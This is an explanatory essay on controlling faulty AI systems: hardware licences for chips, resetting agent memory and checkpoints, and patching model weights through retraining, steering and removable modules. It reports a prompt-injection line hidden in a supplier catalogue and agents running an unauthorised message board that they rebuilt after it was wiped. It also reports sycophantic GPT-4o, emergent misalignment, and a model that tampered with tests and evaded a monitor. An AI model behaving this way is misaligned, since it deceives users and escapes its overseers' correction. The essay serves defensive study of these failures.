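|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft, but then any one regulator can stop every chip, either by refusing to sign or by permanently losing its key. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise, though two regulators would then have to agree to halt a dangerous system.

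Petrie has also worked on a more ambitious design for agreements between countries. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor, attached to each AI chip, that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. A government could use these claims to show a rival that it was keeping to a limit on training.

### How long a licence should last

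If licences last 24 hours, a system whose permission has been withdrawn can run for up to 24 hours more. Shorter licences would stop the system sooner but make a failure of the licensing service more damaging. The table shows how a six-hour outage would affect legitimate users, assuming that chips renew only when their licences expire and expiry times are spread evenly.

| Licence length | Longest run after revocation | Average run after revocation | Chips stopped by the end of the outage | Average working time lost per chip |
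|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | All | 5.5 hours |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | All | 3 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 25% | 45 minutes |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 3.6% | 6 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% | 1.5 minutes |

The last column understates the damage to large jobs. If 1,000 chips with 24-hour licences were training one model, the first licence would expire about 90 seconds into the outage, and losing that chip might interrupt the whole job.

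Renewing licences early would keep chips running through short outages. If each chip replaced its 24-hour licence every 12 hours, it would always have at least 12 hours left, so a six-hour outage would not stop it. The longest a chip could run after revocation would still be 24 hours, but the average would rise from 12 hours to 18.

Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications. In an emergency, they could send licences by satellite or carry them on storage devices. A delay of several days before a chip stops running is acceptable for a stolen chip, which is valuable to a thief only if it works for months, or for a training run that takes months. It is much less acceptable for a running system that might copy its weights elsewhere. Operators would need a faster way to stop that system, with the licence as a backup.

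### Old chips, tampering and stolen keys

Chips that companies have already bought do not have Petrie's security blocks, but his 2024 paper argues that a firmware update could add a simpler licence check to some of these chips. Nvidia's H100 already has two of the features such a check needs: it verifies its firmware and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie thought firmware licensing could be ready within a year in the best case, and a stronger hardware version in two to four years.

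The difficulty is getting owners to install the update. A government could require it, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. These measures would work well with large companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, but someone with smuggled chips has little reason to comply. New hardware also takes years to design, and more years to replace the chips already in use.

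Older chips may also be unable to support short licences. Petrie notes that they may have secure space to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. A chip with room for 100 over a five-year life would need each licence to last about 18 days. Asking the regulator for fresh approval at intervals would avoid this limit but would make the system more complicated.

Tampering is a serious problem because the chip's owner has physical access to it. CNAS says manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with such access. It proposes starting with chips that show visible signs of tampering, which is enough where inspectors can visit. Manufacturers could then work towards chips that resist tampering without inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

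Supporters don't need to make every chip impossible to unlock. Petrie's aim in 2025 was to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, even by a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. Unlocking one chip in a laboratory would not defeat that aim if the same work had to be repeated on each of the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes location checks and periodic authorisation, to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. This standard is sensible for smuggling, but less reassuring for a highly capable AI system that might need far fewer chips to keep running.

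A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could issue valid licences for many chips without touching them. Petrie recommends joint signatures, secure storage and different keys for different batches of chips. An attacker could also destroy the keys, which would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. Backups in several places reduce this risk but create more places to guard.

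### Foreign makers and the people with the keys

A country that can make its own advanced chips can leave out the licence check. CNAS replies that very few countries can make them, and that the United States and its allies could coordinate on design rules while that remains true. The argument is strong for the next generation of chips but weakens as other countries build their own factories. The licence check also gives those countries a reason to build them, since few governments want to depend on hardware that a foreign authority can switch off.

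Whoever signs the licences could abuse that power. A government might withhold renewals from a trading rival or a critical newspaper, and a manufacturer might use renewals to extract higher fees. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not make licensing decisions, because they have conflicts of interest. Joint approval would make abuse harder if the parties were independent. But Petrie's 2025 paper leaves open how the parties would decide whom to authorise, which cannot be settled by hardware.

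Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publicly rejected built-in kill switches and back doors in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have neither and should have neither. He argued that such features would give hackers and hostile governments a single point of failure to exploit. He also cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private communications and turned out to have security flaws.

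CNAS argued in 2024 that operating licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, because the owner would know about the check and the regulator would not need remote access to the chip. A later CNAS report (2024) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example of a well-designed mechanism. This module, found in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device, which helps deter theft.

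This answers the concern about spying better than the concern about control. Apple's customers benefit from the check and can keep using their phones, whereas an operating licence lets an outside party stop a machine by letting the licence lapse. A foreign buyer could reasonably call that a kill switch. Reber's security objection also applies to any design with central keys, though Petrie's proposals to divide those keys among several parties partly address it.

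### What exists, and what Congress may require

Several products have included parts of this system. Intel sold a service called On Demand, in which customers used a licence to activate extra features of a server processor. The processor could run without the licence. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. Nvidia sold China the A800, a chip whose connections to other chips it had slowed to comply with US export rules.

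In December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

There has also been at least one small demonstration of permission controls for AI models. In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of a model (CNAS, 2024). This is still a long way from a licence that can withstand a determined owner. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware location tracking and chip-based restrictions their lowest readiness rating, reserved for technology without even a functional prototype, and gave controls at the data-centre level their highest.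 In 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still presented the CNAS licence as a proposal that needed hardening.

The US Congress is closer to requiring companies to track chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia had privately told him it could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Even if Foster is right, Nvidia could consistently accept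 location tracking and reject kill switches.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The week before, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

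The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it included new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the measures in the text. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, but that is a legal permit rather than a check built into the hardware.

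The version of the Chip Security Act that Newsroom America described in November allowed tracking by inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. Any of these could help officials find a missing chip but wouldn't stop it from running. For that, officials would still need access to the building, its owner's cooperation or a way to cut its power.

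## What a reset removes and what it leaves

Cutting the power stops a faulty AI system, but its owner will usually want to start it again. Supporters of modular AI say people can then return it to a state known to be safe. Drexler proposes doing this before every task by restarting each specialist from the same checkpoint.

Whether a reset removes a fault depends on where the fault is. Suppose the office purchasing assistant has bought forty overpriced chairs from a fraudulent supplier. The company investigates and finds problems in four places:

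- The current task contains a bad instruction. The supplier's catalogue has a hidden line telling AI systems to treat the supplier as approved, and the search worker has read it.
- The memory store contains a false note saying that the supplier always delivers on time.
- The weights give the model a disposition to misread prices in foreign currencies, so the chairs looked cheap.
- The gateway has already sent the payment.

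The table shows what five kinds of reset would do about each problem. The shared service here is a server that keeps copies of suppliers' catalogues for all the workers.

| Reset | Bad instruction | False note | Disposition in the weights | Payment already sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the working state | Cured, unless a worker reads the line again | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Cured if the checkpoint is older than the instruction | Cured only if the checkpoint includes the memory store and is older than the note | Remains | Remains, and the assistant may pay again |
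| Wipe persistent memory | Remains in the session | Cured if the wipe reaches every copy | Remains | Remains |
| Rebuild the shared service | Removes the source if the new copy is clean, but not the text in a running session | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Return to earlier weights | Remains | Remains | Cured if the earlier weights lack it | Remains |

The company would have to combine several resets to clear the instruction, the note and the disposition. No combination would bring back the money.

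### Sessions and checkpoints

Starting a new session is the simplest reset. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its operators only have to check the current prompt and permissions, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory. A new session would remove the hidden instruction from the purchasing assistant, but not from the server's copy of the catalogue. The search worker could read it again on the next order, so the company would have to clean the server too.

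Restarting from a checkpoint preserves more work because a long job can continue from its last good point. What it repairs depends on what the checkpoint includes. Google's toolkit for building agents, ADK, has a rewind feature that restores the state of one session. According to its documentation, the feature does not restore user-level or application-wide data, and developers must restore outside systems themselves. If the false note about the supplier were in a store that all sessions share, it would survive the rewind.

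The checkpoints in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also save the agent's working files. Restoring one deletes files that the abandoned attempt created and returns altered files to their earlier contents, but it can't retract an email the agent has already sent.

Restoring even a genuine, undamaged checkpoint can cause problems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a security study of these mechanisms, describes a rollback that left a genuine security judgment attached to a file nobody had checked. Similarly, the purchasing assistant's reviewer might approve one draft order, and a badly designed restart might apply that approval to a different one.

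A restart can also repeat an action. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents that had made a payment were restored to a checkpoint from before it. They paid again in all ten trials, because they wrote a slightly different request that the receiving system treated as new. *ACRFence* therefore proposes software that records irreversible actions and, after a restart, returns the recorded result instead of repeating the action. For the purchasing assistant, the gateway would have to keep this record where a reset of the other parts could not erase it.

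### Repairing what has already happened

Since a reset can't recall a payment, the company might ask the assistant to put things right itself. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests how well agents do this. It takes 129 mistakes that agents made in simulated phone companies, banks and personal apps, restores the situation just after each one, and has other agents continue from there.

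The agents rarely recovered fully. Without help, even the best of the 12 models did so in only 16% of cases. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the error and explained how to repair it. A full recovery meant correcting the error and finishing the task without damaging anything else. In tasks with a user, it also meant telling the user about the mistake. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, and some of these left a duplicate payment.

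Before testing the agents, Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of the errors and proved that 15 were impossible to fix with the available tools. They could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable. Where they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, it happened as soon as the mistaken action was taken. The company would therefore gain more from holding large payments in the gateway for a few hours than from a better way to restart the assistant afterwards.

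### Deleting one note from memory

Wiping the whole memory store would remove the false note along with everything the assistant had learned about honest suppliers. The company would probably prefer to delete only the false note, but that may not be enough, because memory software often summarizes earlier records, and the summaries remain after someone deletes the originals.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used invented secret codes to test whether an agent could still reveal deleted information. They showed the agent a code, let the software build a summary, and then deleted the original record. When asked directly for the code, the agent gave it in about two-thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never seen the code never produced it.

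This result is not very surprising, since the summaries copied the records word for word. In a more informative second experiment, Saleh and colleagues removed every complete copy of the code but left its components in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three language models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. So deleting every entry in the memory store that names the fraudulent supplier might still leave enough information for the assistant to reach the same false conclusion.

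In these tests, deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the original record stopped the leak. This worked because the researchers had a complete list of which summaries came from which records. A company without such a list would have to choose between an incomplete deletion and wiping everything.

Some memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them, which preserves a history that people can audit. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five such systems with cancelled policies and their replacements. One cancelled policy, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. None of the systems reliably enforced the cancellations. Two returned both policies and always ranked the cancelled one higher, and agents using those two systems chose the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents could not tell which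 policy was current because they received the text of both without the label marking the cancelled one as invalid.

Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks each record and withholds invalid ones from the agent. It works when the memory system reveals which records are invalid or when two records plainly contradict each other. The false note about the supplier might meet neither condition, because nobody had marked it as invalid and no other record in the store contradicted it.

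### Why a fault in the weights comes back

Clearing a session, restoring a checkpoint, wiping memory and rebuilding a server can all change the text that a language model receives, but they do not change its weights, so the model will have the same tendencies as before.

Suppose the model misreads the price in 2% of foreign orders. Over 100 such orders, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

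Resetting the assistant before every order would stop one mistake from leading to another, but it would not change this 87%, because the known state it returns to would include the fault.

OpenAI had a similar experience on a larger scale in July 2026, when it rebuilt a shared service that its agents had been using as an unauthorised message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild erased the agents' notes, but the agents had created a new board by 8 July. The rebuild did not change the model's weights.

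### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

A company can remove a fault from a model's weights by going back to a version without it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after an update made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

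Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

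The fault probably came from several changes combined. The update included separate attempts to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery under control.

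This is good evidence that a company can reset the weights of a very widely used model within about a day of deciding to. But OpenAI was in a favourable position because it still had the earlier version, ran the service itself, and knew which update had caused the trouble. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

Returning to the earlier version removed the update's improvements along with the flattery. It could not undo anything people had done on the faulty model's advice, and OpenAI's account does not mention removing memories that ChatGPT had saved during those days.

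### What a system loses by forgetting

Ding and colleagues point out that lasting memory lets an agent avoid repeating work, adapt to a particular person or project, and improve without retraining. They cite a 2025 study in which agents did better at web tasks when they could look up the user's history. An assistant that remembered nothing would lose these benefits, though it would be the safest choice if resets were the only consideration.

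Companies are already moving towards agents that keep their state for long periods. *Safe to Resume?* cites Tata Steel, which reports deploying more than 300 specialised agents, and the consulting company Cognizant, whose more than 200 agents serve 350,000 employees. These numbers show demand for such agents but don't measure how much of the benefit comes from memory.

Forgetting can also make a system less safe. Once the purchasing company discovers the fraud, the most useful thing it can put in the memory store is a warning about the supplier. If it then returned the assistant to a checkpoint from before the discovery, it would erase that warning, and the assistant might choose the same supplier again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* proposes returning the agent's files and working state to the checkpoint while keeping a short lesson about the failed attempt. Someone still has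 to check that the lesson is correct, because the reset does not remove it.

Memory does not reliably produce these benefits. Ding and colleagues describe research in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction and still violated it most of the time. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Developers can at least keep memory in a form people can read. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stores it in files that users can edit, and ChatGPT lets users view, change and delete saved memories.

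However, reading the notes takes effort, especially when people did not write them. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, 96% of which the system had created without the user's explicit authorisation. ChatGPT users also have to delete saved memories, past chats and files separately. Deletion worked in Saleh and colleagues' tests because of information about which earlier records a memory came from, but the public controls of such products rarely show this.

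Keeping the source of each note also makes errors easier to correct. One study in the survey found that a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than no memory at all, because the agent held to the conclusion and had nothing to check it against. The fix was to save the source first.

The purchasing company could therefore keep invoices and delivery dates in an ordinary database that the assistant can consult, and regularly delete the assistant's own notes. This is close to the catalogue of finished results that Drexler would allow. The company would lose some of what the assistant had worked out, but the assistant could work much of it out again from the records.

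### Choosing a version to go back to

A reset also requires someone to choose an earlier state, and a fault may become visible long after it began. The false note about the supplier could sit in memory for months until someone needed chairs. Going back one week might then restore the note, while going back a year would lose a year of accurate notes.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that makes part of this choice easier. It saves a copy of the agent's whole memory after every change, with a short description of the change. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the software searches the descriptions for the right version to restore. From then on, the agent can retrieve only what was in that version. This works well for someone who knows what went wrong, but it helps less when the company knows only that the assistant has started choosing bad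 suppliers. The saved copies may also contain information that users have since asked the company to delete.

Without a useful description, the company could test old copies of the memory store to find when the fault began. Suppose it has 32 nightly copies and knows that the latest one is faulty. It could disconnect the gateway, restore the middle copy and ask the assistant to order chairs. If the assistant chose the fraudulent supplier, the fault would have begun on or before that night. If not, it would have begun later. Each test halves the number of possible nights, so five tests would find the night it began (2⁵ = 32).

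This method requires a fault that shows up every time. If the assistant made the mistake in only 2% of orders, the company would need about 149 test orders on each copy to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). Testing five copies could then take 745 orders. The company would also have to know what mistake to look for, which OpenAI's experience suggests can be harder.

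Researchers have paid little attention to how agents recover. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, only 27 offered any way to roll an agent back, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

Drexler's proposal assumes that developers can find an early checkpoint without the problem. This was easy for GPT-4o, because the harmful update was only days old and OpenAI considered the previous version's responses more balanced. But a disposition that a model acquired early in training might be present in every checkpoint the developer had saved. The developer would then have to correct the existing weights instead of resetting the model.

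## Whether one faulty part can be patched

A developer with no clean version of a model to return to can patch the existing one in three ways. They can train the model further, which changes its weights. They can find something inside the network and remove or suppress it. Or they can leave the model alone and add a separate part that stops the fault from doing harm.

The table applies each method to the office purchasing assistant, whose shared model misreads prices in foreign currencies.

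| Patch | What it changes | For the currency fault | Signs that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The weights, and so every role that uses the model | Train on foreign orders with the correct prices | The error is gone and unrelated behaviour is the same as before |
| Remove or edit | Chosen weights or patterns of activity | Find and suppress whatever causes the misreading | The error stays away when people rephrase the request or train the model a little more |
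| Add a part | The software around the model | Convert every price before a worker reads it | The new part catches the error and lets good orders through |

For currency conversion, the added part is clearly the best choice, because ordinary software does the job reliably. No ordinary software can substitute for honesty, so a developer whose model deceives or cheats has more reason to try to correct the model itself.

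### What retraining changes

Developers usually retrain a model by fine-tuning, which means continuing a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples. The best-known evidence that this can have wide side effects comes from an experiment first reported in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later tests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention.

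After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The trained model's answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a killer. After the same training, about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

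Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a security class. Since the flawed code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the intention the answers seem to imply.

Stopping the training early is not an easy fix. Betley and colleagues tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after every ten steps of training. The model began to write insecure code before its other answers started to drift, at around step 40, but both tendencies then kept growing.

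Other researchers have found the same effect in more models and with other kinds of data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in four model families, including Qwen3.5. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

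The experiments show that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of those examples. Nobody would deliberately patch a purchasing assistant with bad advice, and a few mistakes among thousands of good examples would be a much milder case. Still, a developer who fixes the currency fault by retraining has to test much more than how the assistant handles currencies.

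### Repairs that hide the fault

The same spread can also help the developer. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model to normal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at this kind of repair in GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code. They trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. After the full 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions.

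Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with an added instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompts look more like the original training. This time 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from a GPT-4o that had never learned the bad habit. The retraining had removed most of the problem, but a developer who used only the standard questions would have thought it was completely gone.

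Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left much more misaligned behavior. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% with the Python instruction. In another test, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

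Another method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction, which developers leave out when they release the model. This often works on ordinary prompts. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the original instruction can bring the behaviour back, and that harmless instructions with similar wording can do the same in some cases.

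To check a repair, a developer needs test prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault. Researchers can write such prompts in an experiment because they chose the data. This is much harder when a fault turns up in a commercial model and nobody knows which examples caused it.

### When clean data makes things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that good examples can create a fault that the bad examples alone did not. One of its experiments uses subliminal learning, in which a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output that has nothing to do with the trait, as long as both models started from the same weights.

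Clarke and colleagues told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined set answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't. Training on Michael's lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer training did not cause the German answers.

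The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the bad examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was graded, under an instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When good answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7%. The same model's rate under the normal instruction was only 4.5%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change.

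Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. In Michael's lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the model then shows no sign of it in conversations about other things. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better clue. In their formula, the share of the trait that passes to the new model is:

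L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With 5,000 bad examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), L is about 3% with no clean examples, 37% with 1,000 closely matching ones and 76% with 100,000. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. This fits their finding that the model never answered in German when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

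These were small models, and the researchers built the bad data themselves. When they removed all the names from the lists, the German answers disappeared in every setting they tried, so developers might be able to prevent the problem by stripping such identifying marks before they combine data from different sources. But the experiments undermine an obvious way of checking a patch, which is to inspect a set of training examples or train a model on them alone. A company could do both and find nothing wrong, but it would still need to test a model trained on those examples together with its other data, much as Drexler's services need testing again whenever someone connects them differently.

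### Editing a finished model

Since retraining changes so much, a way to alter only the cause of the fault would be useful. Researchers can identify patterns of activity in a network, called features, that tend to accompany a particular theme. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs, which they call steering.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models in which harmful fine-tuning had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rates of misalignment. It could also make well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of cases. A single feature can therefore have a wide influence, which makes it a convenient target for both repair and sabotage.

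Other edits have worked less well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one such pattern reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, leaving nearly half of them. In another case, researchers steered a model away from the pattern during training, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. That result comes from one training run per condition and could be a fluke, but it is a reason to be careful about applying an edit at a different stage from the one where it was tested.

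Steering changes a tendency, but developers may also want to delete an ability, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. Doing this to a finished model is called unlearning, and most methods adjust the weights until the model does badly on the unwanted subject. But training spreads knowledge across weights that also serve other purposes, so an adjustment can stop the model from expressing what it knows without erasing it.

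Researchers can test whether unlearning has only suppressed an ability by training the model on the subject again. If it has, the ability comes back much faster than a model without it could learn it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model treated with a leading unlearning method recovered its knowledge of biology in 50 training steps, while a model that had never seen articles on biology or closely related subjects needed 350. The paper also cites studies in which suppressed knowledge returned after training on unrelated tasks, or when someone rephrased the question.

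Keeping the material out of the training data avoids this problem, but sorting so much text is difficult. Shilov and colleagues describe a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The filter would have removed over 8% of the training data. A developer who wanted to offer approved laboratories this knowledge would also have to train a second model.

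### Building parts that come out

If an ability is hard to remove because it is spread across shared weights, developers could try to put it in one place from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Each training example normally produces a small correction, called a gradient, to weights throughout the network. Gradient routing blocks some of these corrections, so that examples on a chosen subject change only a chosen region. After training, the developer deletes the region by setting its weights to zero.

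Shilov and colleagues used an improved version on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted that part, the model needed 350 steps to relearn the subject, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. The method took about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

The method also works with imperfect labels. In a smaller experiment on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so it could have changed any weight. Most of what the model learned from it still went into the Spanish region. After they deleted that region, the rest of the model had learned only as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens (pieces of text) as it normally would from about one million. It appears that once a region has begun to specialise, similar examples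 mostly change that region even when they are unlabelled.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in a specialised programming language, and operators could switch on any combination. One training run took the place of training five separately filtered models. The modules added at most 10% to the active weights in the layers that contained them, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

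When only half the data had labels, deleting modules took the model back to the level an ordinary model reached 60% of the way through its training on those subjects, compared with 85% for filtering. Even the 60% level is far from ignorance, partly because a small model's score on a specialised text depends heavily on general skill with language. The gap between models with and without a module grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. They also warn that some harmful abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

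Cheating is a harder test for removable parts than knowledge of virology, because virology has a fairly clear subject and cheating can appear in any task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that learned to solve number puzzles and also wrote the test that checked its answer. The model could cheat by tampering with the test, and a monitor recognised only one kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another in about 26% of its attempts.

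Ward and colleagues then stopped letting the monitor affect the reward, and used the attempts it flagged to update only a removable set of weights. The model therefore gained nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. Before they deleted those weights, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before its training.

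Of these methods, this one comes closest to removing a bad disposition like a worn part, but performance on the intended task was often worse than with penalties, because some useful learning also ended up in the deleted weights. The method can also fail if the model cheats so often that there are no honest attempts to learn from, or if the cheating that the monitor recognises has too little in common with the cheating it misses.

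### Detachable experts

Many large language models already use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. In an ordinary model of this type, experts tend to specialise in things like punctuation or prepositions rather than subjects like chemistry, and a single task may use nearly all of them. A developer therefore probably couldn't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry by taking out one expert and leaving the others.

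In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) compared an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with one they had trained to use the same group of experts throughout a document. The full models performed about equally well. When the researchers kept only the most relevant 25% of experts for a subject, the ordinary model's score fell by about 10 percentage points and their own model's by about 1. They measured how well the remaining experts worked, but a developer who wants to remove an ability needs to know whether it disappears with the discarded experts.

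*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested removal directly. In its design, organisations train experts on their own private data and join them to a shared public model. Removing an expert guarantees that its data no longer influences the answers. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but left its performance on unrelated tasks about the same.

In a version with four experts, this flexibility lowered performance by a few points. The model averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data at once using twice the computing. A jointly trained model with the same computing budget scored 46.3, so training the experts separately did not waste computing.

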